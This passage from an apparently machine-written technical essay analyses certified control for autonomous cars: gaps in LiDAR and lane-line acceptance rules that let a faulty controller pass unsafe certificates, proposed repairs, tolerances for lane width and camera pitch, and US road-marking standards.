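With this correction, some submitted point falls inside the rectangle, so the beam to that point must have passed through the obstacle. The projection does not invalidate this step, since it only enlarges things nearer than the plane. The proof then assumes that solid surfaces return detectable reflections, which the published version leaves implicit. Bansal and colleagues state this assumption before their own theorems and list dust, smoke, fog, rain and extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces as exceptions.

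### Stated heights without points

The corrected argument also assumes that each stated height belongs to a row of points. The printed rules do not ensure this, so a certificate with two heights and no points can pass.

A controller is unlikely to submit an empty certificate by accident, but a bug could cause a similar failure. Suppose five scan rows cross the lane, and a faulty filter deletes the points of the lowest three without deleting their heights. The certificate then has five heights but only two rows of points. The vertical-spread rule uses the first and last heights, so the certificate passes. The row-separation rule counts rows of points, so it compares only the top two heights. The monitor accepts the certificate, although it contains no evidence about the lower part of the lane, where most obstacles would be.

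Richmond stated in 2020 that a certificate with no points would fail the spread check. This was reasonable for the earlier monitor, which took its heights from the points themselves, but it is not true of the 2021 rules, so the two versions behave slightly differently.

Besides requiring the two lists to have the same length, engineers should require at least one row and at least one point in every row. The rules refer to the first and last items in each list, and an empty list has neither. The published Python code would stop with an error on an empty list, so the system must also treat an error in the monitor as a rejection.

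### Who supplies the limits

Letting the controller choose most of the other values is dangerous too, as it is with *gap*. The 2021 paper also lists *d* and the four edges of the lane among the certificate's parameters, and no rule checks that they make sense. For example, no rule checks that *left* is less than *right*, which the lemma assumes.

A faulty controller could reverse the edges by setting *left* to 1 m and *right* to −1 m, and *top* to −1 m and *bottom* to 1 m. It could then submit one row containing a single point, far away and directly in front of the scanner, with a stated height of zero. The point's horizontal position is 0, which is less than *left* and greater than *right*, so the row passes the horizontal-spread rule. The stated height passes the vertical-spread rule in the same way. A single point has no neighbours to compare, so all six rules hold, and the controller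 has certified the lane with one laser reading.

The controller should supply a value only if no wrong value could get an unsafe certificate accepted. The scan points meet this test if the sensor signs them. The stated heights also meet it after the repairs above, because the monitor compares them with the points and the requirement allows for the remaining error. The other values have to come from the trusted side.

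| Value | Where the monitor should get it |
|---|---|
| *d* | a signed speed reading and the assumed braking rate |
| *left*, *right* | the width of the lane |
| *top*, *bottom* | the height of the vehicle and the height of the scanner above the road |
| *gap*, *step*, *dev* | the smallest obstacle that the car must detect |
| *h*(*i*), *p*(*i*, *j*) | the controller |

If *gap* becomes stricter at higher speeds, as Richmond recommends, the monitor must use the signed speed reading to choose its value. Otherwise, a controller could report a low speed and get both a shorter distance and a wider *gap*.

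### The space that the beams cover

With these repairs, the rules imply a requirement about the pyramid of space the beams pass through, which has its tip at the scanner and the rectangle as its base. A reader could easily take the published requirement to mean a box-shaped stretch of lane instead.

The difference is large near the car. With the scanner at the centre of the car's front, the pyramid's width at a distance *z* is

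*width* = 3.66 m × *z* / *d*

for a 12-foot lane. A car 1.9 m wide fits inside the pyramid only where *z* / *d* is at least 1.9 / 3.66, or about 0.52. Over the first 52% of the stopping distance, part of the car's own path is therefore outside the space that the certificate covers. For a car that needs 40 m to stop, this is the first 21 m. At 10 m ahead, the pyramid is only 0.92 m wide, less than half the width of the car. In total, about a quarter of the road surface that the car is about to drive over is uncovered.

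The pyramid also narrows vertically, which matters most for a scanner on the roof. The example scanner in Bansal et al. is 2.18 m above the ground. If the pyramid's base reaches the road 40 m ahead, the pyramid's lower edge is still 1.09 m above the road at 20 m, and a small child there could be entirely below it. The controller cannot cover this space with lower beams, because they hit the road before 40 m and the minimum-distance rule would treat the road as an obstacle.

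The detection method of Bansal and colleagues has no such rule, but it has a blind area close to the car because the scanner's lowest beam first reaches the road at 6.7 m. They excluded the 5,194 objects closer than this, out of 98,224, from their evaluation. They suggest covering the area with additional sensors mounted lower on the car.

For stationary obstacles on a straight road, earlier certificates cover the space that the current one misses, because every spot the car reaches was once just inside the stopping distance, where the pyramid is wider than the car. This reasoning fails for a car that has just pulled away, because it has no earlier certificates. It also fails if the stopping distance jumps. When a car at 10 m/s gets permission to drive at 20 m/s, *d* goes from 10 m to 40 m in one step, and no certificate has covered the full width of the path between 10 and 21 m ahead.

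Earlier certificates don't protect against something that enters from the side. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a stopping distance of 40 m. A pedestrian 40 m ahead and 3.3 m to the side of the lane's centre line starts walking towards that line at 1.4 m/s. The pedestrian enters the lane after about one second, when the car is 19 m away, and the car hits them a second later. The pyramid is always too narrow to reach the pedestrian, so the monitor accepts every certificate up to the collision. Braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have cut the energy of the impact by almost half, although the car would still have hit them.

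### Repairing the coverage

One possible repair is to keep track of where an unseen person or vehicle could be. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), which concerns planning around blind spots, does this on a grid. At each step, the possible hidden obstacles must be outside the space that the sensors currently show to be free, and within reach of where hidden obstacles could have been a step earlier:

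*H*(now) = *R*(*H*(before)) without *F*(now)

Here *H* is the set of places where something could be hidden, *R* is *H* plus everywhere it could have moved since, and *F* is the observed free space. The calculation deliberately overestimates *R*, so that its errors are on the safe side. It also assumes that hidden objects stay within predefined areas, so engineers could account for the pedestrian only by defining an area that includes both the lane and the ground beside it.

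A monitor with this memory would be much less tolerant. In the two seconds the car takes to cover 40 m, someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 m. To rule out a collision, a certificate would have to show that nobody is within 2.8 m of either side of the car's path, a strip about 7.5 m wide in total. Many streets have people or parked cars within that distance.

Using past observations in more detail can rule out some hidden road users. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) discards possible hidden vehicles that are incompatible with what the car has already observed, then searches the remaining trajectories for the most harmful. Because it works from a sample of possibilities, it is better suited to finding dangerous test cases than to proving that none exist.

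A more modest repair is to change the minimum-distance rule, which currently requires every point to be at least *d* ahead. The rule could also accept a closer point if it lies to the left or right of the lane, because the beam must have crossed the lane without hitting anything. The controller could then submit beams that fan out towards the sides of the car, and a reflection from a parked vehicle beside the lane would count as evidence that the space in between is clear. The monitor would have to limit the angle between neighbouring beams instead of their distance on the plane, since some beams would meet the plane far outside the lane.

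Under this rule, the monitor would have rejected the certificate soon after the pedestrian stepped into the lane. The rule does not cover the space below the beams of a roof-mounted scanner. Covering that space still requires lower sensors or a reliable way to recognise the road surface. If engineers make neither change, they should at least state the requirement only for the pyramid, so that nobody relies on the certificate for the rest of the lane.

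### A checklist for acceptance specifications

The same kinds of mistake can occur in specifications for other sensors and actions. Before relying on a proof that a specification implies its requirement, engineers can work through these checks:

- Try the rules on empty lists and on lists with one item. A rule about every point holds automatically when there are no points, and a rule about neighbours holds when there is only one.
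- Find every pair of lists that are supposed to correspond, and add a rule that their lengths match.
- For each number in the rules, write down which component supplies it. If it is the controller, substitute the value that would help an unsafe certificate most.
- Push every tolerance to its limit in the direction that makes the hole larger, then add them up. A tolerance that applies on both sides of an obstacle counts twice.
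- Match each assumption of each lemma to the rule that guarantees it, including assumptions that look too obvious to check, such as the left edge being to the left of the right edge.
- Draw the space that the evidence covers, from above and from the side, and compare it with the space that the vehicle will pass through. Mark any part that depends on earlier certificates, and write down what could have moved into it since.

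## Writing the criteria for lane lines

The LiDAR rules assume the lane's position is known. A car finds its lane mainly with a camera. In the MIT project, Jackson and colleagues (2019) at first thought the certificate scheme "would likely not work for camera-based perception", because no selection of pixels would convincingly support the controller's reading of the scene. A white pixel, for example, could come from a lane marking, a van or a patch of sunlight. They suggested using signed map segments and a signed GPS reading as evidence of where the lane runs.

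By 2020 the project had built a camera certificate anyway. It avoids having to select pixels by including the whole image, and the monitor does some simple image processing of its own. Jackson and colleagues list these contents:

- the camera image in which the controller found the lane lines;
- the left and right lines, each written as a second-degree polynomial in the bird's-eye view, which shows the road from above;
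- the transformation matrix, which converts positions in the bird's-eye view into positions in the camera image;
- filter thresholds, which determine how bright or how sharply edged a pixel must be to count as part of a possible marking.

A second-degree polynomial has the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*². Here *x* is the distance ahead of the car and *y* is the distance from the left side of the view. Three numbers therefore describe each line, with *a* setting its position, *b* its direction and *c* its curvature.

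Roughly, the two lines must be the boundaries of the lane the car is in. The monitor applies two tests, and a certificate must pass both. The geometric test checks that the lines are parallel and correctly spaced, and the conformance test checks that they match markings in the image.

A lane-line certificate addresses only perception errors, so correct lines don't guarantee that the car will stay between them. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) sorts real lane-keeping failures into errors of perception, planning and control. It also reports that current systems deviate significantly more than human drivers on curved roads.

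### The geometric test

In a camera image, parallel lane lines appear to converge towards the horizon. The bird's-eye view removes this effect, so lines that are parallel on the road are also parallel in the view.

The monitor takes points along the left line. At each point it follows the normal, the direction at right angles to the line, until it meets the right line, and it measures the distance between the two. If *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ are these distances and *w* is the legal width, we can write the test as

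max(*d*) − min(*d*) ≤ τ

|mean(*d*) − *w*| ≤ δ

The upper condition requires the distance to stay nearly constant, and the lower one requires the average to be close to the legal width. Lanes on US freeways are 12 feet (3.66 m) wide. Jackson and colleagues say only that the distance must remain "relatively constant", and bounding the difference between the largest and smallest values is just one way to make that exact. Their 2020 and 2021 papers give no values for τ or δ. Together, the two conditions keep every measured width within τ + δ of the legal width.

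Two details need settling before a program can run this check. A normal is a straight line and the right lane line is usually a parabola, so finding where they meet means solving a quadratic equation, which can have two solutions or none. The specification should require the monitor to use the nearer crossing on the right-hand side and to reject the certificate if there isn't one. It should also fix the stretch of road that the test covers. The gap between two lines that meet 60 m ahead narrows by only about 30 cm in the first 5 m, so a controller could make them look almost parallel if it were allowed to choose a short stretch.

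Exact parallelism is too strict a criterion, even for a perfect controller on a perfect road. Suppose the left line is *y* = 0.001*x*², a right-hand bend with a radius of about 500 m, and the right line is the same curve moved 3.66 m to the right. The lines are 3.66 m apart everywhere when measured straight across the view, but the distance along the normal is about 3.64 m at *x* = 50 m and 3.59 m at 100 m. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, the same shift gives a distance along the normal of only 3.28 m at 50 m.

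A careful controller can make the lines much closer to parallel than shifting alone does, by curving the right line slightly more. That line is on the inside of the bend, so its radius is smaller. Raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.0010073 keeps the distance along the normal within a millimetre of 3.66 m for the whole 100 m. The lines are still not exactly parallel, because a curve at a constant distance from a parabola is not itself a parabola. But the difference is so small that the tolerance is needed mainly for detection errors and variation in real lanes, and hardly at all for the choice of polynomials.

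The table shows how several pairs of lines fare over 100 m. In every pair except the bend, the left line is straight.

| Proposed pair | Width at 0, 50 and 100 m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The true lane on a straight road | 3.66, 3.66, 3.66 m | passes |
| The bend with the shifted copy | 3.66, 3.64, 3.59 m | passes if τ is at least 7 cm |
| The left marking and a false line that converges with it | 4.66, 3.66, 2.66 m | fails constancy, although the mean is exactly 3.66 m |
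| The left marking and the far side of the next lane | 7.32, 7.32, 7.32 m | fails width |
| The true lane moved 1.83 m to the left | 3.66, 3.66, 3.66 m | passes |

The converging line could be a strip of tar that runs diagonally across the road. Its average distance from the left marking is exactly right, so a monitor that checked only the average would accept it.

The last pair is wrong by half a lane and still passes. The test compares the lines only with each other, so it doesn't limit the pair's position, direction or curvature. A controller could pass by submitting the same two parallel lines in every cycle, without using any data about the road.

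### The conformance test

To tie the lines to the road, the monitor compares them with the camera image in four steps.

1. It turns the image into a map of possible markings. A pixel counts if it is brighter than a threshold or if an edge detector, such as the Sobel operator, finds a sharp change in lightness there.
2. It uses the transformation matrix to convert the two proposed lines from the bird's-eye view into the camera image.
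3. For each converted line it makes a filter, a small template with positive values along the line and negative values elsewhere. A slight blur allows for small errors, and the bottom of the template carries more weight because errors close to the car matter more.
4. It slides the left template over the left side of the map, and the right template over the right side, and gives each position a score called the cross-correlation. The best score must exceed a fixed threshold, and the position that achieves it must lie on the proposed line.

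The score is the sum of each template value multiplied by the pixel beneath it. For example, a template three pixels wide might have the values −1, 2, −1. If a pixel is 1 for a possible marking and 0 for bare road, a thin line under the centre (0, 1, 0) scores 2. A broad bright patch (1, 1, 1) scores 0, because the negative values cancel the positive one. A thin line one pixel to the side (1, 0, 0) scores −1. The negative values stop a white van or a sunlit stretch of road from counting as a lane line.

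The position condition catches lines that have the right shape but are in the wrong place. If the proposed line is half a lane too far left, the template scores best when it slides away from that line and back over the real marking. The test would therefore normally reject the shifted lane in the table.

Searching each side of the image separately also helps to establish which lane the car is in. The next lane to the right has real markings at the correct spacing, but its left marking is the car's own right marking, which appears on the right side of the image, so the left-side search would not find it. This works less well on bends. If the two sides meet in the middle of the image and the car is centred in its lane, the left line of the 500 m bend crosses into the right side about 43 m ahead. Losing the line beyond that point matters less because the template gives extra weight to its near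 part.

The conformance test can't replace the geometric test, because many things on a road look like a thin line. The diagonal strip of tar would match the conformance test's template very well. Passing both tests requires two line-like features that are parallel and a lane's width apart, which is a much rarer coincidence. It can still happen, for example after road works, when the old markings may remain faintly visible beside the new ones and are also parallel and correctly spaced.

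The filter thresholds weaken the test because the controller supplies them. A faulty controller could lower the edge threshold until a crack in the tarmac shows up as a line. It could also raise both thresholds until a dull but genuine marking disappears and a strip of glare becomes the best match on that side. As with the limits in the LiDAR rules, the monitor can't accept these values unchecked and should at least restrict them to a range that engineers have tested.

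### Why the matrix has to come from a trusted source

The transformation matrix is more dangerous still. It has three rows and three columns, and it sends a point (*x*, *y*) in the bird's-eye view to the image position (*u*, *v*):

*u* = (*t*₁₁*x* + *t*₁₂*y* + *t*₁₃) / (*t*₃₁*x* + *t*₃₂*y* + *t*₃₃)

*v* = (*t*₂₁*x* + *t*₂₂*y* + *t*₂₃) / (*t*₃₁*x* + *t*₃₂*y* + *t*₃₃)

Multiplying all nine entries by the same nonzero number does not change the mapping, so the matrix has only eight free parameters. Each pair of corresponding points gives two equations. Four pairs therefore determine the matrix, as long as no three of the points in either view lie on one line.

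This lets a controller pass the geometric test with any two straight lines in the image. It picks two points on each line, away from where the lines cross. In the bird's-eye view, it draws a rectangle 3.66 m wide and calculates the matrix that maps the rectangle's corners to the four points. It then submits the rectangle's long sides as its lane lines, which are exactly parallel and the right distance apart. When the monitor converts them into the image, they land on the two chosen lines, so they also pass the conformance test if those lines are distinct enough.

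We can try this on the diagonal strip of tar. Suppose the camera is in the centre of the lane, 1.2 m above a flat road, points straight along the lane and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A point *x* metres ahead and *y* metres to the right appears 1,000*y*/*x* pixels to the right of the image's centre and 1,200/*x* pixels below the horizon. The left marking is genuine. The strip of tar starts 10 m ahead, where the right marking should be, and is 1 m further left at 40 m ahead.

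| Line | Position in the image, 10 m ahead | Position in the image, 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Left marking | 183 pixels left, 120 below the horizon | 46 pixels left, 30 below |
| Strip of tar | 183 pixels right, 120 below the horizon | 21 pixels right, 30 below |

The supposed lane narrows from 3.66 m to 2.66 m and fails with the correct matrix, but it is 3.66 m wide throughout and passes with a matrix calculated from these four points.

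If the controller supplies the matrix, rejecting any that doesn't describe a plausible camera would catch only crude errors unless the limits were very tight. In the example, the two lines become parallel and 3.66 m apart if the matrix describes a camera tilted up by about 0.57°, turned about 0.87° to the right and mounted 10 cm lower than the real one, and none of these values looks suspicious.

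The project's original monitor used a fixed matrix to convert the image into the bird's-eye view, instead of converting the lines into the image. This allowed a special filter for dotted lines. Jackson and colleagues abandoned this version because it worked less well on curvy roads and with varying camera angles. openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance software they were testing, already calculated its own matrix, so they added that to the certificate. They say this gave the monitor "more flexibility while remaining simple".

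In the same example, a fixed matrix gives wrong distances and widths if the front of the car dips by 0.57° under braking. A point on the road 40 m away appears to be 60 m away, and the lane there appears about 5.5 m wide. At a real distance of 10 m, the lane appears about 4.0 m wide. The lines therefore appear to spread apart, and the monitor rejects a good lane.

A fixed matrix leads to wrong rejections when the car tilts, while a matrix from the controller can lead to wrong acceptances. Using the controller's matrix also makes the code that calculates it part of the trusted base, which the 2020 paper does not mention. A safer design would combine the camera's known mounting position with a signed, up-to-date measurement of its angle to the road. The measurement would have to be accurate to well under half a degree, because an error of about half a degree is enough to hide a false line or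 reject a real one. Any remaining error would count towards the tolerances of the geometric test.

### Trials on recorded drives and taped lanes

Jackson and colleagues tried the monitor on openpilot's output for recorded drives from the comma2k19 dataset, which included roads other than highways and difficult lighting, such as a rainy night. The monitor caught wrong lane lines several times. Some of the errors were hard to see in the camera image but much clearer from above, where the proposed lines could not form a plausible lane. This supports the choice to run the geometric test in the bird's-eye view.

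openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds in every one of these cases. That does not make the errors harmless. At 70 mph a car covers about 94 m in three seconds, and a car 1.9 m wide has less than 90 cm to spare on either side of a 12-foot lane. But the drives were recordings, so the monitor had no effect on the car, and the trial could not show whether stepping in would have helped.

Each certificate was about 45 KB, nearly all of it the image, compared with about 3 KB for the average LiDAR certificate. Checking one took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 70 mph travels between 5 and 6 m. Jackson and colleagues accept that this is too slow for a production car, but expect better code and more compression to solve the problem.

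They also tested the monitor on the one-tenth-scale racecar, with coloured tape as lane lines and a simple lane detector that used no machine learning. They added tape in the wrong places until the detector reported false lines, and the monitor rejected them every time. The false lines came from real tape, so they probably matched the image well. If so, the geometric test was responsible for most of the rejections, and the trial is weak evidence about the conformance test.

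A later thesis from the project, Chow's *Certified Control in autonomous vehicles with visual lane finding and LiDAR* (2021), covers similar material. It uses real driving data, the racecar and simulation software, and presents examples in which the monitors detect unsafe situations and respond to them.

These examples show that the method can work, but not how often. The 2021 paper by Jackson and colleagues describes the experiments as "not exhaustive" and says that the monitor distinguished bad lines from good ones in most cases. Neither paper reports how many frames the monitor checked, what share of wrong lines it missed or what share of correct lines it rejected, so readers cannot judge how sensitive or tolerant it is.

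Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, do give such figures for a different kind of lane checker, designed to catch attacks in which someone alters the image to make a lane detector detect false lines. The checker follows each proposed line, cuts out a short strip of pixels at right angles to it at every point, and stacks the strips into a small, straightened picture of the line. A three-layer neural network then classifies the picture as real or fake.

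When attackers could change every pixel slightly, the checker missed 3.9% of the fake lines, or 9.8% if the attack was also designed to fool the checker. It wrongly rejected about 4% of the real lines. The checker missed fewer of the attacks that changed only a patch of the image, between 0.5% and 2.3%.

If a monitor wrongly rejected 4% of good lines, and errors on the left and right were independent, it would reject nearly 8% of good pairs. At 0.18 seconds per certificate, it would wrongly reject a pair every two or three seconds. Real errors would cluster in difficult stretches of road, but a car that brakes at every rejection would still need a far lower rate of wrong rejections.

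The design of Xu and colleagues also lacks an exact acceptance specification, which certified control is meant to provide, because their checker, though small, is still a neural network trained on examples. The fake lines they made for training start on a real marking and drift away from it with distance, so other kinds of false line may be harder for the checker to recognise. It also checks each line separately and could accept a pair that is much too far apart, which the geometric test would catch with very little computation.

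### Correct lines that the monitor rejected

The openpilot trial revealed two causes of wrong rejections. Cars queuing at traffic lights hid the lane lines, although the design assumes that both lines are always at least partly visible. On a highway, heavy traffic or a car changing lanes could also hide them. In another case, the right-hand line was so faded that its correlation score stayed below the threshold.

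Jackson and colleagues suggest that the controller could handle faded lines by adjusting the filter thresholds for each image. The openpilot recordings contained no such thresholds, so the trial used constant values and did not test the idea. A controller with this ability could also adjust the thresholds to bring out a crack. For hidden lines, they suggest building up evidence over several frames, so that a car passing in front of a marking does not immediately invalidate it. The monitor would then need to remember earlier certificates, which would make it harder to verify.

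They also argue that certified control exposes the problem of poor markings rather than creating it. Designers who are willing to rely on faded lines can set weaker criteria and accept less confidence, or road authorities can paint better lines. The argument holds for worn paint, because the image then contains little evidence of a lane and no criterion can change that. But it doesn't cover the queue at the traffic lights, where the markings may be perfect and the driving software can often tell where the lane is from the cars themselves, which the certificate can't include as evidence.

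Jackson and colleagues call the lane-line certificate "inherently less trustworthy" than the LiDAR certificate because lane lines are a convention. Even if the monitor detects two parallel stripes 3.66 m apart, the certificate still depends on the assumptions that a road authority painted them, that they are still in force and that they lie on the road surface and not, for example, on a concrete barrier. The step from the specification to the requirement rests on these assumptions, and the papers contain no proof of it like the one for LiDAR. According to the project's web page, which MIT CSAIL last updated in April 2022, the focus had by then moved to LiDAR, partly because each LiDAR point carries physical information that a single pixel lacks.

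### Detectors that make their lines parallel

The lack of a proof also makes the geometric test's reliability depend on how the controller works. The repaired LiDAR rules exclude large obstacles no matter how the controller chose its points. The geometric test gives no such guarantee, but it is useful because the wrong lines this particular detector produces usually fail it.

Xu and colleagues describe a common type of detector that labels each pixel of the image according to the lane line it belongs to. The software then fits a curve to each group of pixels. These steps don't force the lines to be parallel, so if two lines are parallel and correctly spaced, that is some evidence that both are right.

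A developer could easily remove this evidence by penalising the detector during training whenever its lines are not parallel, or by having the controller adjust the curves afterwards. In the MIT design, the controller already fits the curves, so it could fit both lines together and force them to be parallel. This can be useful because most lanes have parallel sides, and a clear marking on one side can help to locate a faint one on the other. But the output would then pass the geometric test even if it was wrong.

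A more accurate detector could in this way make the whole system less safe. Suppose an ordinary detector gets the lines wrong in 10 frames out of 1,000, and the geometric test catches 8 of them, so 2 wrong pairs get through. A detector that always produces parallel lines might be wrong in only 5 frames, but the geometric test would catch none of them, and all 5 would get through. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the conformance test.)

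The conformance test would still catch many of these errors. If the detector mistakes a crack for the left marking and places the right line parallel to it, the right line will usually lie on bare tarmac. The test is most likely to miss an error that begins some distance ahead. At a motorway exit, for example, the detector might follow the correct left marking for 20 m and then swing towards the exit, with the right line bending to match. Both lines would match the paint near the car, where the template has the most weight, but not further ahead, where it has the least. A high score for the near part could then raise the whole line's score above the threshold.

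Engineers could reduce this risk by scoring the near, middle and far parts of each line separately and requiring every part to pass, but the test would then reject more correct lines where traffic hides the road ahead. They should also collect the wrong lines that their own detector produces and measure what share of them each test rejects. If the geometric test rejects almost none, they shouldn't count it as independent evidence in the safety argument. They would need to repeat the measurement after each round of training, because a new version of the detector may make different mistakes.

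## Setting tolerances and responding to rejection

Both lane-line tests depend on limits for which the MIT papers give no values. Tightening a limit catches more wrong lane lines but also stops more cars that are in no danger. In 2021, Jackson and colleagues answered the objection that such limits are arbitrary by arguing that trade-offs are inevitable in any complex system, and that certified control can work with whatever limits the designer thinks appropriate. That is fair, but it leaves the designer to choose the values.

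A designer can start by adding up the variation that a correct pair of lines can show. This variation comes from differences in the width and shape of lawful lanes and from errors in the car's measurements. A limit below the total will reject some correct lines. If the detector's typical mistakes also fall within the total, no limit will separate correct lines from incorrect ones, and the designer has to measure more accurately or change the test.

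### How wide a lawful lane can be

The 12-foot width in the geometric test is the standard for freeways. FHWA's *Lane Width*, from the Federal Highway Administration, gives these ranges for the United States:

| Road | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12 ft (3.6 m) | 12 ft (3.6 m) |
| Single-lane ramp | 12–30 ft (3.6–9.2 m) | 12–30 ft (3.6–9.2 m) |
| Arterial | 11–12 ft (3.3–3.6 m) | 10–12 ft (3.0–3.6 m) |
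| Collector | 10–12 ft (3.0–3.6 m) | 10–12 ft (3.0–3.6 m) |
| Local road | 9–12 ft (2.7–3.6 m) | 9–12 ft (2.7–3.6 m) |

No single tolerance around 12 feet suits every width in this table. Accepting a 9-foot local lane requires a tolerance of 0.91 m, and accepting the widest ramp requires about 5.5 m. With a tolerance that large, the monitor would also accept the outer edges of two adjacent freeway lanes as the edges of one lane. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Lane and Shoulder Widths* also lists wide ramps, at 14 feet without kerbs and 22 feet with them.

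Freeway lane widths also vary. Engineers can depart from the national standards if they get approval for a design exception. FHWA's *The Design Exception* describes a case in Iowa where engineers narrowed the two inside lanes in each direction by 6 inches to make room for 8-foot shoulders. FHWA's *Use of Narrow Lanes and Narrow Shoulders on Freeways* discusses narrowing lanes to fit more traffic onto an existing urban freeway.

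The painted lines also add some ambiguity to the measured lane width. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the US national standard for signs, signals and markings, sets the width of a normal line at 4 to 6 inches (FHWA, *Markings*, 2023). Measuring between the outer edges of two 6-inch lines instead of the inner edges adds 30 cm to the result, so the acceptance specification should state which part of the line to measure from. Double lines add more ambiguity because a detector may lock onto either stripe. The manual recommends a gap of no more than twice the line width, so the centres of two 6-inch stripes can be 46 cm apart.

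### Lawful lanes whose lines are not parallel

Some correct pairs of lines fail the constancy condition, the part of the geometric test that limits how much the width can vary. The table lists common layouts.

| Layout | How the markings run | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bend widened for trucks | The lane gets wider into the bend and narrower out of it | Can fail at either end of the bend |
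| Lane that ends | The edge line moves inwards until the lane is gone | Fails if the lane narrows quickly enough |
| Exit with a tapered slowing lane | The solid edge line leaves with the ramp, and a dotted line continues along the through lane | Passes with the dotted line, fails with the solid one |
| Entrance with a tapered merging lane | The ramp's edge line closes in on the through lane, and a dotted line between them is optional | Fails if there is no dotted line to follow |

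Widening on bends allows for the rear wheels of a long vehicle, which cut the corner. A trailer's rear axle 12 m behind its coupling runs about 70 cm inside the coupling's path on a bend of 100 m radius, but only about 14 cm inside on a bend of 500 m radius, so the problem is mostly confined to sharp bends.

The manual requires the dotted line at exits, so the through lane keeps two parallel boundaries. But the solid line is easier to see. If the detector follows it, the detected lane widens, and a car that keeps to the middle drifts towards the exit. The test is meant to reject that pair of boundaries. The manual is less helpful at entrances. If the merging lane first runs parallel to the road, a dotted line must cover at least half the distance to the end of the taper, but if the lane tapers throughout, the dotted line is optional.

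A lane that ends is a harder case, because the detector may have found both lines correctly. If a 3.66 m lane closes evenly over 220 m, it is 50 cm narrower at 40 m ahead of the car than at 10 m. The car has to change lanes soon, so there is some reason to refuse a certificate for continuing in the lane. However, stopping in the lane would be a poor substitute for merging.

Writing a separate criterion for each of these layouts makes more sense than raising the tolerance until they all pass, because the test would then rule out very little. For instance, one criterion could require the width to shrink at the rate the road's design specifies.

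### Half a degree of pitch

Measurement errors can make a perfectly parallel lane look like one that is ending. Suppose the camera is 1.2 m above a flat road and the transformation to the bird's-eye view assumes that it is level. A load in the boot then tilts the car's nose up by 0.5°. Every point on the road now appears lower in the image, so the software places it too close to the car and makes the lane too narrow. The apparent width is

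*w*′ = *w* / (1 + *xε*/*h*)

where *w* is the true width, *x* is the distance ahead, *h* is the height of the camera and *ε* is the pitch error in radians (0.5° is about 0.0087). If the nose dips instead, *ε* is negative.

| Distance ahead | True width | Nose 0.5° up | Nose 0.5° down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3.66 m | 3.41 m | 3.95 m |
| 20 m | 3.66 m | 3.20 m | 4.28 m |
| 40 m | 3.66 m | 2.84 m | 5.16 m |

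With the nose half a degree up, the lane's apparent width varies by 58 cm between 10 and 40 m, so the monitor rejects a good lane unless its tolerance is at least that large. With the nose half a degree down, the width varies by 1.21 m. A tolerance of 1.21 m would accept the diagonal strip of tar from the earlier example, which comes only 1 m closer over the same distance. A monitor that allows for half a degree in both directions therefore can't catch the error the geometric test was meant to catch.

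For small angles, a pitch error looks like lines converging at an angle *w*/*h* times as large. Here the ratio is about three, so half a degree of pitch looks like one and a half degrees of convergence. Mounting the camera higher reduces the effect, but a car has limited room for that.

Checking a shorter stretch of road leaves the nose-up error about as hard to tell apart from the converging strip of tar. Between 10 and 20 m, the error changes the width by only 22 cm, but the strip also converges by only 33 cm, instead of 1 m. A shorter stretch does help with other sources of error, such as bends and changes of gradient further on, but it has two drawbacks. Broken lane lines usually consist of 10-foot segments with 30-foot gaps, so a 10 m stretch can contain less than 1 m of paint on one side. And if the car has to be able to stop within the stretch it has checked, 20 m limits it to about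 14 m/s, or 32 mph, at a deceleration of 5 m/s².

A signed measurement of the pitch can be used to correct the error itself. To keep the variation below 20 cm between 10 and 40 m, the measurement has to be accurate to about 0.11°. Sensors that measure the suspension height at each axle would have to detect a difference of 5 or 6 mm over a wheelbase of 2.8 m. An inertial sensor alone would not be enough, because it measures the car's angle to the horizontal rather than to the road. On a 5% slope it would report 2.9° even when the car is parallel to the road and the camera needs no correction.

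Acceptance criteria can vary by road type, with narrow limits on freeways, wider ones on ramps and special rules for known tapers. This accommodates lawful variation but does not reduce the pitch error. The monitor can't take the road type from the controller, because a faulty controller could report a ramp and get a limit of 30 feet. Jackson and colleagues proposed in 2019 using signed map segments and a GPS reading as evidence of the lane layout, and these could also supply the road type. The map would then become part of the trusted base, and it would be wrong wherever road works had moved the lanes since the last survey. GPS can also be too imprecise to distinguish a freeway from a service road beside it.

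Of the three remedies, only measuring pitch makes a good lane easier to distinguish from a converging one. Designers would probably need both the pitch measurement and road types, since neither replaces the other. Shortening the range is better kept for low speeds.

### What US rules require of road markings

Poor paint can also make a monitor reject a good lane, as happened with the faded line in the openpilot trial. US standards for road markings have risen since Jackson and colleagues suggested that self-driving cars might need better markings, but not enough for a monitor to rely on them.

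The main change concerns retroreflectivity, a measure of how much of a headlamp's light a marking sends back towards the driver. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2022) requires road agencies to have a method designed to keep retroreflectivity above 50 units (millicandelas per square metre per lux) for lines along roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. It recommends, but doesn't require, 100 units on roads with limits of 70 mph or more.

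The rule took effect on 6 September 2022 and gave agencies four years to comply. Minnesota Local Road Research Board's *LRRB Resources for FHWA Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity Requirements* (2024) gives the deadline as 6 September 2026, which has now passed. The deadline applied only to putting a maintenance method in place. A trade association of road-safety companies asked FHWA to also set a deadline for the markings themselves to meet the minimum, but FHWA declined. The agency expected the rule to lead to about $26 million a year in extra repainting nationwide.

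Designers of a monitor should also note what the minimum leaves out:

- It applies to dry roads, so it promises nothing about a rainy night.
- Agencies may exempt roads with fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day and markings that street lighting makes adequately visible.
- They may also exempt dotted lines that extend a marking through an interchange, which are often the lines that keep a through lane parallel at an exit.
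- Markings can fall below it for a time after snow clearance, equipment breakdowns or shortages of material.

FHWA based the retroreflectivity levels on the needs of older drivers, with an average age of 62, and expected driver-assistance and automated systems to benefit too. But a marking that a person can follow may still score too low in a particular correlation test. Retroreflectivity also does not affect contrast in daylight, such as between white paint and pale concrete. The manual permits black markings to increase that contrast but does not require them.

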